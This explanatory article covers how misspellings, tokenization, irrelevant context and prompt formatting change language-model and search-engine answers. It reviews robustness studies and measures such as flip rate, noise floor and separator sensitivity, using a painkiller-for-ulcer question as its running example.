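# Brittleness of language models to misspellings, formatting and context, and its effect on search answers

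## What brittleness means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. The prompt is all the text that goes into the model, including instructions, examples, background text and the question. A model is brittle if it changes its answer when an edit to the prompt leaves the meaning unchanged, or keeps its answer when an edit reverses the meaning.

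Someone with a stomach ulcer might ask a model whether to take paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) or ibuprofen for pain. The medical answer is settled, and the usual advice is paracetamol, because ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and make an ulcer bleed. There are many ways to ask the question, and five are enough here.

| Version | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Which painkiller is safe for someone with a stomach ulcer, ibuprofen or paracetamol? | Paracetamol |
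| Misspelled | Which painkiler is safe for somone with a stomach ulcer, ibuprofin or paracetamol? | Paracetamol |
| Laid out differently | QUESTION: Which painkiller is safe for someone with a stomach ulcer? OPTIONS: (A) ibuprofen (B) paracetamol | Paracetamol |
| Preceded by irrelevant text | The museum opens at ten and closes at five, except on Mondays. Which painkiller is safe for someone with a stomach ulcer, ibuprofen or paracetamol? | Paracetamol |
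| Negated | Which painkiller is not safe for someone with a stomach ulcer, ibuprofen or paracetamol? | Ibuprofen |

The misspellings, the new layout and the museum's opening hours are surface changes, meaning edits to spelling, spacing, layout or surrounding text that leave the question's meaning intact, so the answer should stay the same. Adding "not" is a much smaller edit than adding the sentence about the museum, but it changes the question's meaning, so the answer should change too. These two expectations need separate tests, because a model that answered "paracetamol" to every question would pass the first test and fail only when given the negated version.

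*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents the two tests as part of CheckList, a method that adapts the software engineering practice of checking a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. An invariance test checks whether the output stays the same after an edit that should not matter. A directional expectation test checks whether an edit moves the output in the direction it should. The paper's best-known trials used sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative, on tweets addressed to airlines. Swapping two neighbouring letters ("thakns" for "thanks") changed the prediction in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases across five systems. Adding a phrase like "You are lame." should never make a tweet more positive, but Google's commercial classifier gave a clearly more positive score in 34.6% of cases.

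Those classifiers are long obsolete, but the tests can also be used on chatbots. Ribeiro and colleagues tested negation with simple sentences whose correct label they already knew, which they call a minimum functionality test. Treating a negated question as a directional test extends their scheme slightly, but the extension is natural because anyone can say which way the answer should change.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

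Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words. A misspelling can break a familiar word into several rare tokens. In *perturber*, which describes an IBM tool for making such edits, Tran (2026) treats all surface changes as having the same effect, in that a person sees the same text but the model receives a different sequence of tokens.

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, weighting some much more than others. The vector at "safe" can take in the "not" just before it, and the vector at the end of the question can take in "ulcer" and the names of the two drugs. Irrelevant text, such as the museum's opening hours, adds tokens that attention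 can draw on and moves everything after it to later positions. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step checks whether two prompts mean the same thing, so the model processes two versions of the same question as different inputs.

Most chatbots sample, meaning they draw each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives the correct drug, "paracetamol", a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one, "ibuprofen", 0.3, the same prompt would produce "ibuprofen" about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the output is fixed, at least in theory, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025).

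In practice the output still varies. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of the remaining variation to server load. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, and to 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. The differences are tiny, but they matter when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compares several kinds of chip, reports a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between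 0.2 and 0.8.

### How a search engine finds text for an answer

Many people use language models through a search engine, where another program first finds the text for the model to use. Lexical retrieval finds documents by the words they share with the query. Its standard method, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones and adjusts for document length. This works well unless someone misspells a rare word that the search depends on.

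An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, built so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. "Stomach ulcer" and "gastric ulcer" should have similar embeddings even though they share only one word. Dense retrieval turns the query and the documents into embeddings and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches documents, the system puts them into the prompt with the question, and a language model writes its answer from them. An edit to the question can therefore harm the answer at two points, by changing which documents the search returns and how the model uses them.

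Google shows two kinds of direct answer above its ordinary results. One is the featured snippet, a passage Google copies from one web page. It chooses the page based on how helpful it is and how well it answers the question. The snippet uses the website's own words, but copying can still change their meaning. In 2021, for example, a snippet presented "do not" warnings about seizures as instructions.

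An AI Overview is an answer that Google's language model writes from several web pages. According to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), a customised Gemini model works with the ranking systems of ordinary search, and more than 1.5 billion people were using the feature by May 2025. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and recommends asking multiple versions of a question, which amounts to running an invariance test by hand.

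### Counting changed answers

Researchers usually start from accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. The accuracy drop is accuracy on clean prompts minus accuracy on edited ones. With several edited versions, researchers can also measure the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst versions.

The drop from the clean prompt can differ from the gap between the best and worst edits, because an edit sometimes helps. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, padded the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks with stray spaces, quotation marks and line breaks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.87 points on average under the worst padding, but its best and worst paddings were 3.32 points apart, so on some benchmarks a padded prompt must have beaten the clean one. Gaps of a few points are also enough to change how models rank. Across all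 the edits in the study, a single edit changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

Accuracy drop and spread are both calculated from total scores, so they can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and after an edit, 10 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become right. The model still scores 80, so its accuracy drop is zero. But its flip rate, the share of questions whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, is 20%. If these were patients' questions, ten patients who used to get good advice would now get bad advice.

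This happens with real models. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words had a net effect on accuracy near zero for every model, but changed around fifty of each model's answers. A closer parallel to the worked example is compression, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a 198-question test on which compression turned 17.17% of a model's answers from right to wrong and exactly 17.17% from wrong to right. This is the extreme case, and such a tie can happen by luck on a short test, but luck is a less likely explanation for the wider pattern. In half of the 145 comparisons where accuracy had not changed at all, the compressed model differed from the original on more than 7% of the questions.

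Flip rates from different papers need some care. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts only changes between right and wrong, and adds that counting moves from one wrong answer to another would raise its multiple-choice figures by roughly a further 20% to 40%. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, count every changed answer. On that count two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, both changed about 19.5% of their answers when a false health claim preceded the question, yet accuracy fell by 6 points in Qwen and 8 in GPT-4.1-Nano, because Qwen more often moved between wrong answers. (A false claim is new content and no mere surface change, so these figures do not measure brittleness proper.)

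Romanou and colleagues go further and ask how much of the unevenness in a model's results comes from the prompts and how much from the questions. They score every answer 1 or 0, for every question in every version, and split the variance of the scores in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D])+\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)]$$

Y is the score, D the question and P the version of the prompt. The first term after the equals sign is large when some questions are consistently easy and others hard. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. For example, if a model sees two questions in four versions each, and gets one right every time and the other right twice, the terms are 0.0625 and 0.125, so differences between prompt versions account for two thirds of the variance. In the *Brittlebench*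 data, that share reached about half for some models. *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so the share includes chance variation as well as the effect of the edits, and the paper treats it as an upper bound.

Correcting for chance requires knowing the noise floor, the amount of apparent change that random sampling produces even when the prompt stays the same. It can be high. Consider again the model that gets 80 of 100 questions right. Two runs on the clean prompts will show no flips if the model always gets the same 80 right, but they will disagree on about 32 questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32) if it has an 80% chance on each. In the second case, a flip rate of 20% after an edit would be no evidence of brittleness.

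Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, estimate the floor by repeated sampling. They sample 20 answers to each bare question and 20 more with irrelevant text in front. They draw imitation "before" and "after" groups, both from the bare-question answers, and subtract the change between these groups from the observed change. Both of their measures, Instability (INS) and worst-tail degradation (WTD), require this correction. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), another study of compression, uses a simpler method. It reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to see how many answers flip without compression.

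*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rougher comparison of repeats and edits. At temperature zero, the older model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs on exact repeats and 57% on edited prompts. This is still the right comparison to make, but both figures count harmless rewording, so neither gives the rate at which the answer itself changed.

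### Errors, chance and attacks

Public reports of chatbot errors seldom include a second run of the same prompt, let alone a measure of how much the answers vary between identical runs. Quite different faults can also look the same in a screenshot.

A model that recommends ibuprofen for the ulcer in every version of the question, whether clean, misspelled or otherwise edited, is consistently wrong but not brittle to those edits. It would pass every invariance test, because these tests compare its outputs with each other and not with the correct answer. Repeating the question is the only way to distinguish brittleness from random variation. If each spelling is tried only once, a different answer could come from either the typo or random sampling, and several tries of each are needed to tell which.

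Brittleness and random variation also tend to affect the same questions, which makes them harder to separate. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French questions and found that flips from right to wrong were concentrated among questions whose two most likely answers had close probabilities before the edit. Sampling is also most likely to produce different answers from run to run on those questions.

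In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the text to make the system misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction in invisible characters. Tran's catalogue of 68 edits marks hidden instructions as out of scope for robustness tests and keeps natural changes that a real user could produce. It also keeps look-alike letters, although spoofers use them, because the text still reads the same and carries no added instruction.

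Measuring brittleness requires judging that an edit has not changed the meaning, and researchers judge this differently. Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost; 99.8% of the cases they checked passed. Tran used a stricter test, in which a language model judged whether both texts meant the same. Layout and padding edits scored a perfect 1.00, but word-level edits, which include typos, split words and dropped words, scored only 0.74. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence of brittleness when the edit added a blank line than when it removed two words from a sentence.

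## How a misspelling changes what a model reads

A person reads "stomach ulcre" as "stomach ulcer" with two letters swapped. A language model receives text only as tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokenizer splits it into, so one mistyped letter can change several tokens.

### From letters to tokens

Many language models use a byte-pair encoding tokenizer. It starts from very small pieces, usually single letters in English, and joins neighbouring pieces by following an ordered list of merges. The list comes from counting which pairs occur most often in a large body of text, so common words end up as one token and rare strings stay in pieces.

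To see what a typo does, suppose a tokenizer applies four merges in order. It joins "u" and "l" into "ul", then "c" and "e" into "ce", then "ce" and "r" into "cer", and finally "ul" and "cer" into "ulcer".

| Typed | Pieces after all merges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ulcer | ulcer | 1 |
| ulcre | ul, c, r, e | 4 |
| ulcar | ul, c, a, r | 4 |
| (word left out) | none | 0 |

In "ulcre" the "c" is no longer next to the "e", so the second merge fails, which makes the last two fail too. Real lists have tens of thousands of merges or more, and the pieces of a misspelled word are often longer than single letters, but words break up the same way.

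Token-edit distance measures the change as the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. In the invented example, swapping two letters gives a distance of four (one replacement and three insertions), while leaving the word out gives a distance of one. In an Amazon study, *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this distance on five families of real tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama. On average, one wrong character produced a distance of 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one missing word produced a distance of 1.0 to 1.7.

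The paper's headline figure is larger because it compares equal rates of damage rather than single edits. By that measure, wrong characters cause 4 to 10 times as much disturbance as missing words. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Character noise at 10% therefore affects about four times as many words as removing 10% of the words.

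### Wrong letters and missing words

Tao and colleagues tested how much this disturbance matters for nine embedding models, the kind used in dense retrieval, and 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They replaced characters at random or removed words, at rates of up to 50%.

The embedding models had to judge how similar two sentences are, and the researchers compared their judgments with people's. With 10% of the words missing, the nine models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score. With 10% of the characters wrong, they kept only 51% to 63%. A simple curve describes the decline:

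$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A)$$

Here ρ(ε) is the score when a share ε of the text is damaged, k is how fast the score falls, and A is the part of the score that noise can destroy. A was close to 1 for all nine models. For missing words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in every model. For wrong characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, so the models lost quality several times faster and differed more from each other.

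The tokenizers explain much of that difference. Under character noise, the standard deviation of the nine models' curves was 14.2% of their mean. Within two groups of models that shared a tokenizer, it fell to 5.6% and 8.6%.

Training explains why the models behaved so similarly when words were missing. All nine had gone through contrastive training, which adjusts a model until sentences with related meanings have similar embeddings and unrelated sentences have different ones. Tao and colleagues took eight other encoders (models that turn text into vectors) without this training and found that k for missing words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After they trained all eight on the same 50,000 sentence pairs, k fell to between 1.41 and 1.57, so every model was more robust than the best had been before. Under character noise, the same training reduced the spread between models from 29.7% to 13.0%, which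 is still a clear difference. Training can teach different models to handle missing words similarly, but each tokenizer splits a misspelled word differently before the model processes it.

For the language models, the researchers compared next-token probabilities before and after the damage. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. At a damage rate of 10%, it averaged about 0.30 for wrong characters and 0.17 for missing words. Larger models did no better. Among the Qwen2.5 models tuned to follow instructions, the divergence under character noise was 0.306 at 3 billion parameters and 0.362 at 72 billion. The divergence includes changes in all the probabilities, and many of those changes would not alter the answer.

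Word edits moved the embedding about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens, so token-edit distance doesn't fully capture an edit's effect. Deleting "ulcer" removes the word entirely, while misspelling it as "ulcre" leaves pieces from which a model may still work it out.

### Where the attention goes

The broken pieces then go through the model's attention step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that the pieces take attention away from the words that matter, an effect they call attention diversion. They measure it as the share of all attention that goes to tokens from corrupted words.

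The study put one typo in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters. For comparison, it inserted fillers such as "um". With letters swapped in 10% of words, the share of attention diverted to the misspelled words was 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Qwen3.5-9B. With 30% of words affected, it rose to 17% and 53%. Fillers never drew more than 2.5%. Some of the increase from typos is unavoidable, because misspelled words make up more of the prompt, but their share of attention was often larger than their share of the tokens. In one maths problem, keyboard errors lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the pieces of the misspelled words drew 67% of the attention. The model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the question.

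In 4,160 cases where a model had answered the clean question correctly, Zhu and colleagues then compared the answers that flipped to wrong with those that stayed right. The flipped cases had more diverted attention, kept fewer of the original tokens and gained more new ones, most clearly when the corruption was light or moderate. This evidence is correlational, and it links flips more strongly to broken words than to diverted attention. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation, the study's measure of how badly words break up, was associated with 1.93 times the odds of a flip, compared with 1.26 times for the same increase in diverted attention.

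The causal evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers ran each model on a misspelled maths problem but replaced parts of its internal computation with the corresponding parts from the correctly spelled version. They replaced the attention pattern, the vectors that represent the tokens, or both. The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy that each replacement recovered. A negative figure means that the replacement reduced accuracy further.

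| Restored from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
| Token vectors only | +56 | +25 | −27 | +21 |
| Both | +71 | +54 | +45 | −50 |

With only 100 problems per model, these figures are rough, and Qwen's are especially unstable because typos had lowered its accuracy by only 14 points. Restoring the clean attention pattern helped none of the four models, though it should have if diverted attention alone caused the harm. Weakening the attention to unusual tokens lowered Llama's accuracy on maths problems by up to 31 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the pieces to reconstruct part of the intended word, which would mean that some of the "diverted" attention is useful.

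In another experiment, researchers took maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and put typos either in that sentence or in the sentences needed for the solution. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the typos were in the needed sentences and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant one, although the typos diverted attention in both cases. This is causal evidence that damage to the needed tokens lowers accuracy, at least on maths problems in fairly small models. There is much less evidence that diverted attention lowers accuracy by itself.

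The study's attempt to rule out prompt length as the cause is weaker. Llama answered 64.2% of 500 problems correctly with keyboard errors and 66.2% when harmless words made the prompt equally long instead, a difference of ten problems. Across the paper, keyboard errors in 10% of words lowered the same model's score on the same benchmark by 5 points in this experiment, 18 in the main results and 38 in a test on 100 problems. Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide range, so differences in prompt wording or scoring probably contributed.

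### Same letters, different tokens

A typo puts wrong letters in the text and gives the model unfamiliar tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) separates these two effects through retokenization, which splits the text into different but valid tokens without changing any characters. For example, a model that normally receives "probable" as one token receives "prob" and "able" instead.

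OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, handled text cut into unusual tokens well, even though standard training uses only the tokenizer's usual way of cutting text. The researchers showed it a passage cut in an unusual way and measured how well it then predicted the same passage cut normally. Its average surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each token was, fell from about 2.5 to 0.06 nats, so it had clearly recognised the text. During training, the vectors for the two versions grew more alike in every layer the researchers examined except the last, but never became identical.

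The remaining difference was enough to change answers. The model made many attempts at each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. It solved the most problems from the ordinary prompts, fewer from prompts with typos and the fewest from retokenized prompts. Unfamiliar tokens can therefore worsen a model's performance even when every letter is correct.

Typos did less harm than retokenization, even though they change the letters as well as the tokens. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos make the attempts more varied, which helps because a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The two treatments also differed in strength, since the typos changed single letters in the description of the problem, while retokenization could recut every token in the task and produced the longest prompts. The experiment does not show how much of an ordinary typo's harm comes from the change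 in tokens alone. That share probably also depends on the model, since Qwen3-8B did almost as well on retokenized prompts as on ordinary ones, while the Gemma and Pythia models did much worse.

A small test by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the kind of pieces a word is split into matters more than the number of pieces. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 maths problems with errors typical of scanning software, such as reading "rn" as "m". These errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, but the model answered 91% of the problems correctly, compared with 79% with swapped letters and 95% on clean text. The researchers think scanning errors did less harm because they leave pieces that are familiar from training.

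### What typos cost in accuracy

The main experiments in the attention study used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. With 10% of words misspelled, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 87.8% to about 81% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, its score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with fillers.

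The maths losses overstate brittleness, because some of the typos fell on numbers. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the question, and no reader could tell that the writer meant 48. Swapping the digits of a dose would change a patient's message in the same way. In a sample of 237 cases with swapped letters, 77% of correct answers became wrong when a typo hit a number, and 33% when it did not. The 33% is still high, but only those errors are clearly failures to understand a question whose meaning had not changed.

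Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided the problem by leaving numbers unchanged. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors on the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages. It replaces letters with ones from neighbouring keys, adds or drops letters, and swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. It puts errors in long words more often than in short ones, as people do. English readers judged about two-thirds of its sentences natural, compared with about one-third when the program did not use the keyboard layout.

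The researchers tested 18 open models on tasks including reading comprehension, maths and translation. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' relative drop in score at one typo per ten words, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | under 5% |
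| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models handled misspellings better than smaller ones, but larger Qwen models did not. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised Gemma's and Qwen's scores on both clean and misspelled questions, so the gap between the two kinds of question stayed about the same. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, also raised scores, but the tuned models often lost as many points to typos as the untuned ones, and sometimes more.

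The effect of typos depended heavily on the task. Typos at this rate hardly affected judging whether one sentence follows from another, at least in Qwen, but they did lower maths scores. With four typos per ten words, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% in maths. The effect also varied by language. At one typo per ten words, Gemma's average score rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell in Russian from 57.3 to 50.5. Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and 5.6% in English.

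Zhao and colleagues also found that realistic typos do less harm than random ones. With four typos per ten words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 42.7% of maths problems when the errors were based on keyboard layout and 26.0% when they were random. One likely reason is that training text already contains common human typos. This suggests that tests using random letters, like those in the Amazon study, are harsher than ordinary typing.

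#### Typos in a larger commercial model

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model that is no longer the company's newest. They used 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks and misspelled 10% of the words. With reasoning switched off, the model averaged 90.8% on clean questions, 81.5% with keyboard errors and 85.8% with swapped letters. With reasoning set to high, so that it worked at length before answering, it averaged 90.5% on clean questions, 75.8% with keyboard errors and 81.8% with swapped letters.

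The paper concludes that reasoning makes typos more harmful, perhaps because an early misreading carries through more steps. The evidence is thin, because each question is worth a full point on its benchmark and the pattern was inconsistent. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, keyboard errors lowered the model's score by 8 points with reasoning and 16 without. It is safer to conclude that reasoning did not protect this model from typos. They also lowered its score by 19 points on the yes-or-no questions, where numbers are unlikely to explain the drop.

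#### Japanese typing errors

In Japanese, a small typing error can change a whole word before the text reaches the tokenizer. People usually type a word's sound in Roman letters, and a program called an input method converts it into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" produces the word for "participation". If the typist swaps the last two letters, the program receives "sanak" and produces two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

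Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated these errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. They changed about 10% of the eligible words or characters and left the answer choices unchanged.

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
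| Two Roman letters swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| One Roman letter replaced before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Letters and digits in wide Japanese form | 61.0% |

Only errors made before conversion clearly hurt performance. They lowered scores on a set of common-sense questions by 11 to 12 points on average. Choosing a wrong word that sounds the same made almost no difference, even though it can completely change the literal meaning. In one question, the word for "currently" became the word for "original sin", and the model still named the right games console.

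The small effects in the lower half of the table call for some caution. The wrong words came from a preset list, and the last two errors can only be made in Latin letters or digits, so many questions may have changed very little. Each of the 384 questions is worth about a quarter of a percentage point, so a difference of 0.1 on the average is not meaningful.

### Misspelled search queries

Lexical retrieval cannot match "ibuprofin" to pages about ibuprofen, but it can still match the other words in the query. Dense retrieval computes the query's embedding from its tokens, so one misspelling can change the embedding of the whole query.

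Tao and colleagues tested nine embedding models on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and research abstracts. They damaged the queries but not the documents, then scored the first ten results, giving more credit for relevant documents near the top. The models kept 92% to 97% of their score when 10% of the words were missing, but 56% to 77% when 10% of the characters were wrong.

That is heavy damage, since a query of 120 characters would contain about twelve random errors. The test does not measure the effect of a single typo, but it does show where the weakness lies, and the researchers conclude that correcting spelling before the search helps most in systems of this kind. A typo is also harder to recover from in dense retrieval than in a chatbot's prompt. A language model can often work out a misspelled word from the rest of the question, but if the search has missed the right page,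 the model has nothing correct to draw on.

### Training on typos, and reading without tokens

One remedy is to put typos into the training data. Tao and colleagues trained an embedding model on pairs of texts, half of which paired a clean sentence with a copy containing wrong characters. When 10% of characters were wrong, the model kept 59% of its score on clean text, compared with 52% for a model trained only on clean text. Training on a mix of several kinds of noise slowed the decline from wrong characters at least as well, without making the model worse at handling missing words.

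They did the same with two Qwen2.5 language models, which learned either to sort news stories by topic or to label film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters wrong | 30% of characters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
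| 7 billion parameters, reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with noise. Training with noise lowered accuracy on clean text by 3 or 4 points in two of the four rows, although the paper describes it as preserved. Those two rows also lost accuracy when 10% of the characters were wrong. All four rows gained accuracy when 30% were wrong, but that is far more than most people mistype. For ordinary typing, the benefit of training with noise is uncertain and depends on the model and the task.

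A more radical remedy is to drop multi-letter tokens. A model that takes single characters as input receives "ulcre" as five familiar units with two in the wrong order. Tao and colleagues tested this approach with CANINE, a character-based encoder from 2022, by giving it the same contrastive training as three encoders that use ordinary tokens. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49% to 55% of theirs. When words were missing, all four did about equally well.

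CANINE still lost 30%, so reading text character by character reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that typos and scrambled letters cut the scores of character-level translation systems by tens of points.

Some newer models read bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and most Japanese characters take three. These models avoid the tokenizer's sudden changes, but their input is much longer. "Ulcer" becomes five units where a tokenizer might produce one, and in a standard attention layer, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Pixel models read an image of the text, so words that look similar remain similar as input. Swapping two letters alters only a small patch of the picture, and "rn" looks almost the same as "m". However, images of text are awkward for writing answers.

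## How the layout of a prompt changes the answer

A language model receives different tokens for each layout of a question, though a reader barely notices the difference. Here is the ulcer question in two layouts.

```
Question: Which painkiller is safe for someone with a stomach ulcer?
(A) ibuprofen
(B) paracetamol
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Which painkiller is safe for someone with a stomach ulcer?
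I. ibuprofen ; II. paracetamol
ANSWER -
```

The first prompt ends with a colon and the right continuation is "B". The second ends with a dash and the right continuation is "II".

A prompt's layout can change in four ways. The first is the separators and spacing between its parts, such as colons, dashes and line breaks. The second is the order of the solved examples or answer options. The third is the document format, such as running prose, a table or Markdown (a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type). The fourth is the output form the prompt requires, such as a single letter or JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange data).

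### Separators and spacing

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) found a difference of 76 percentage points in accuracy from formatting alone, the most quoted figure on this subject. The paper defines a small grammar for prompts. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text, and another string joins the fields. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same labels in the same arrangement, so they can differ only in capitals, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. Extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would type.

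For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew ten equivalent formats at random, kept the solved examples and their order fixed, and measured the spread in accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points. The 76-point spread, from LLaMA-2-13B, was an extreme, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of a LLaMA-2 model.

The spread tends to grow as researchers try more formats. With 320 formats, a compressed LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5, which the researchers had to score by another method, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The famous number describes the worst pair of layouts for one model on one task, and the models tested were from 2023 or earlier and had mostly not learned to follow instructions. It is therefore a poor guide to how much a small formatting change, such as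 adding a dash, reduces a current chatbot's accuracy.

The study also found no formats that are good in general. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

#### One character between examples

Benchmark prompts often show a model a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Meta and New York University, changed only the character between those examples, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst separator.

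| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The paper's summary gives a gap of 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, but its full results include a lower score that widens the gap to 25.0. The benchmark matters more than model size. Changing the separator barely affected three of the four models on ARC-Challenge, while the largest model had the widest gap in the table on CommonsenseQA.

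GPT-4o's score on MMLU varied even more, from 33.0% when "?" separated the examples to 78.6% when "@" did. The question mark and the colon account for most of that gap. With the other separators, its scores ranged from 61.0% to 78.6%.

Su and colleagues claim that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead, but their full MMLU results for the three smaller models only partly support this. With a line break, Gemma leads with 54.0%, just ahead of Qwen (52.5%) and Llama (52.0%). With an exclamation mark, Qwen leads with 65.0%, followed by Gemma (60.2%) and Llama (48.0%). Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama comes first only if the models use different separators, which is not how models are normally compared.

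To explain the effect, the researchers used a lookup task in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model must return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The researchers also used feature ablation, which removes pieces of the input and records how much the output changes. When line breaks replaced spaces, the score for the key that the model needed rose by 25%, and the paper concludes that a good separator steers attention to the relevant text. However, this score measures how much the answer depended on the key, not attention itself, and the evidence covers only one model and one task. In the earlier experiments with typos, restoring the clean attention pattern did not restore accuracy, which is another reason to treat the explanation with caution.

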